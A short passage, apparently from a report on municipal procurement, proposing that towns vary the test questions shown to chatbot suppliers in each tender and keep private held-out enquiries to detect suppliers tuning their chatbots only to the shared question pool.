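The towns can limit this by drawing a different sample for each tender and recording which suppliers have seen which questions. Each town should also write 200 enquiries of its own, for €2,000, and keep them out of the pool. Two hundred are too few to detect a small weakness in one town, but the 20 towns together have 4,000, which can serve as a parallel test. If suppliers' chatbots improve only on the pool, the towns can pay for new questions before the next round of tenders.
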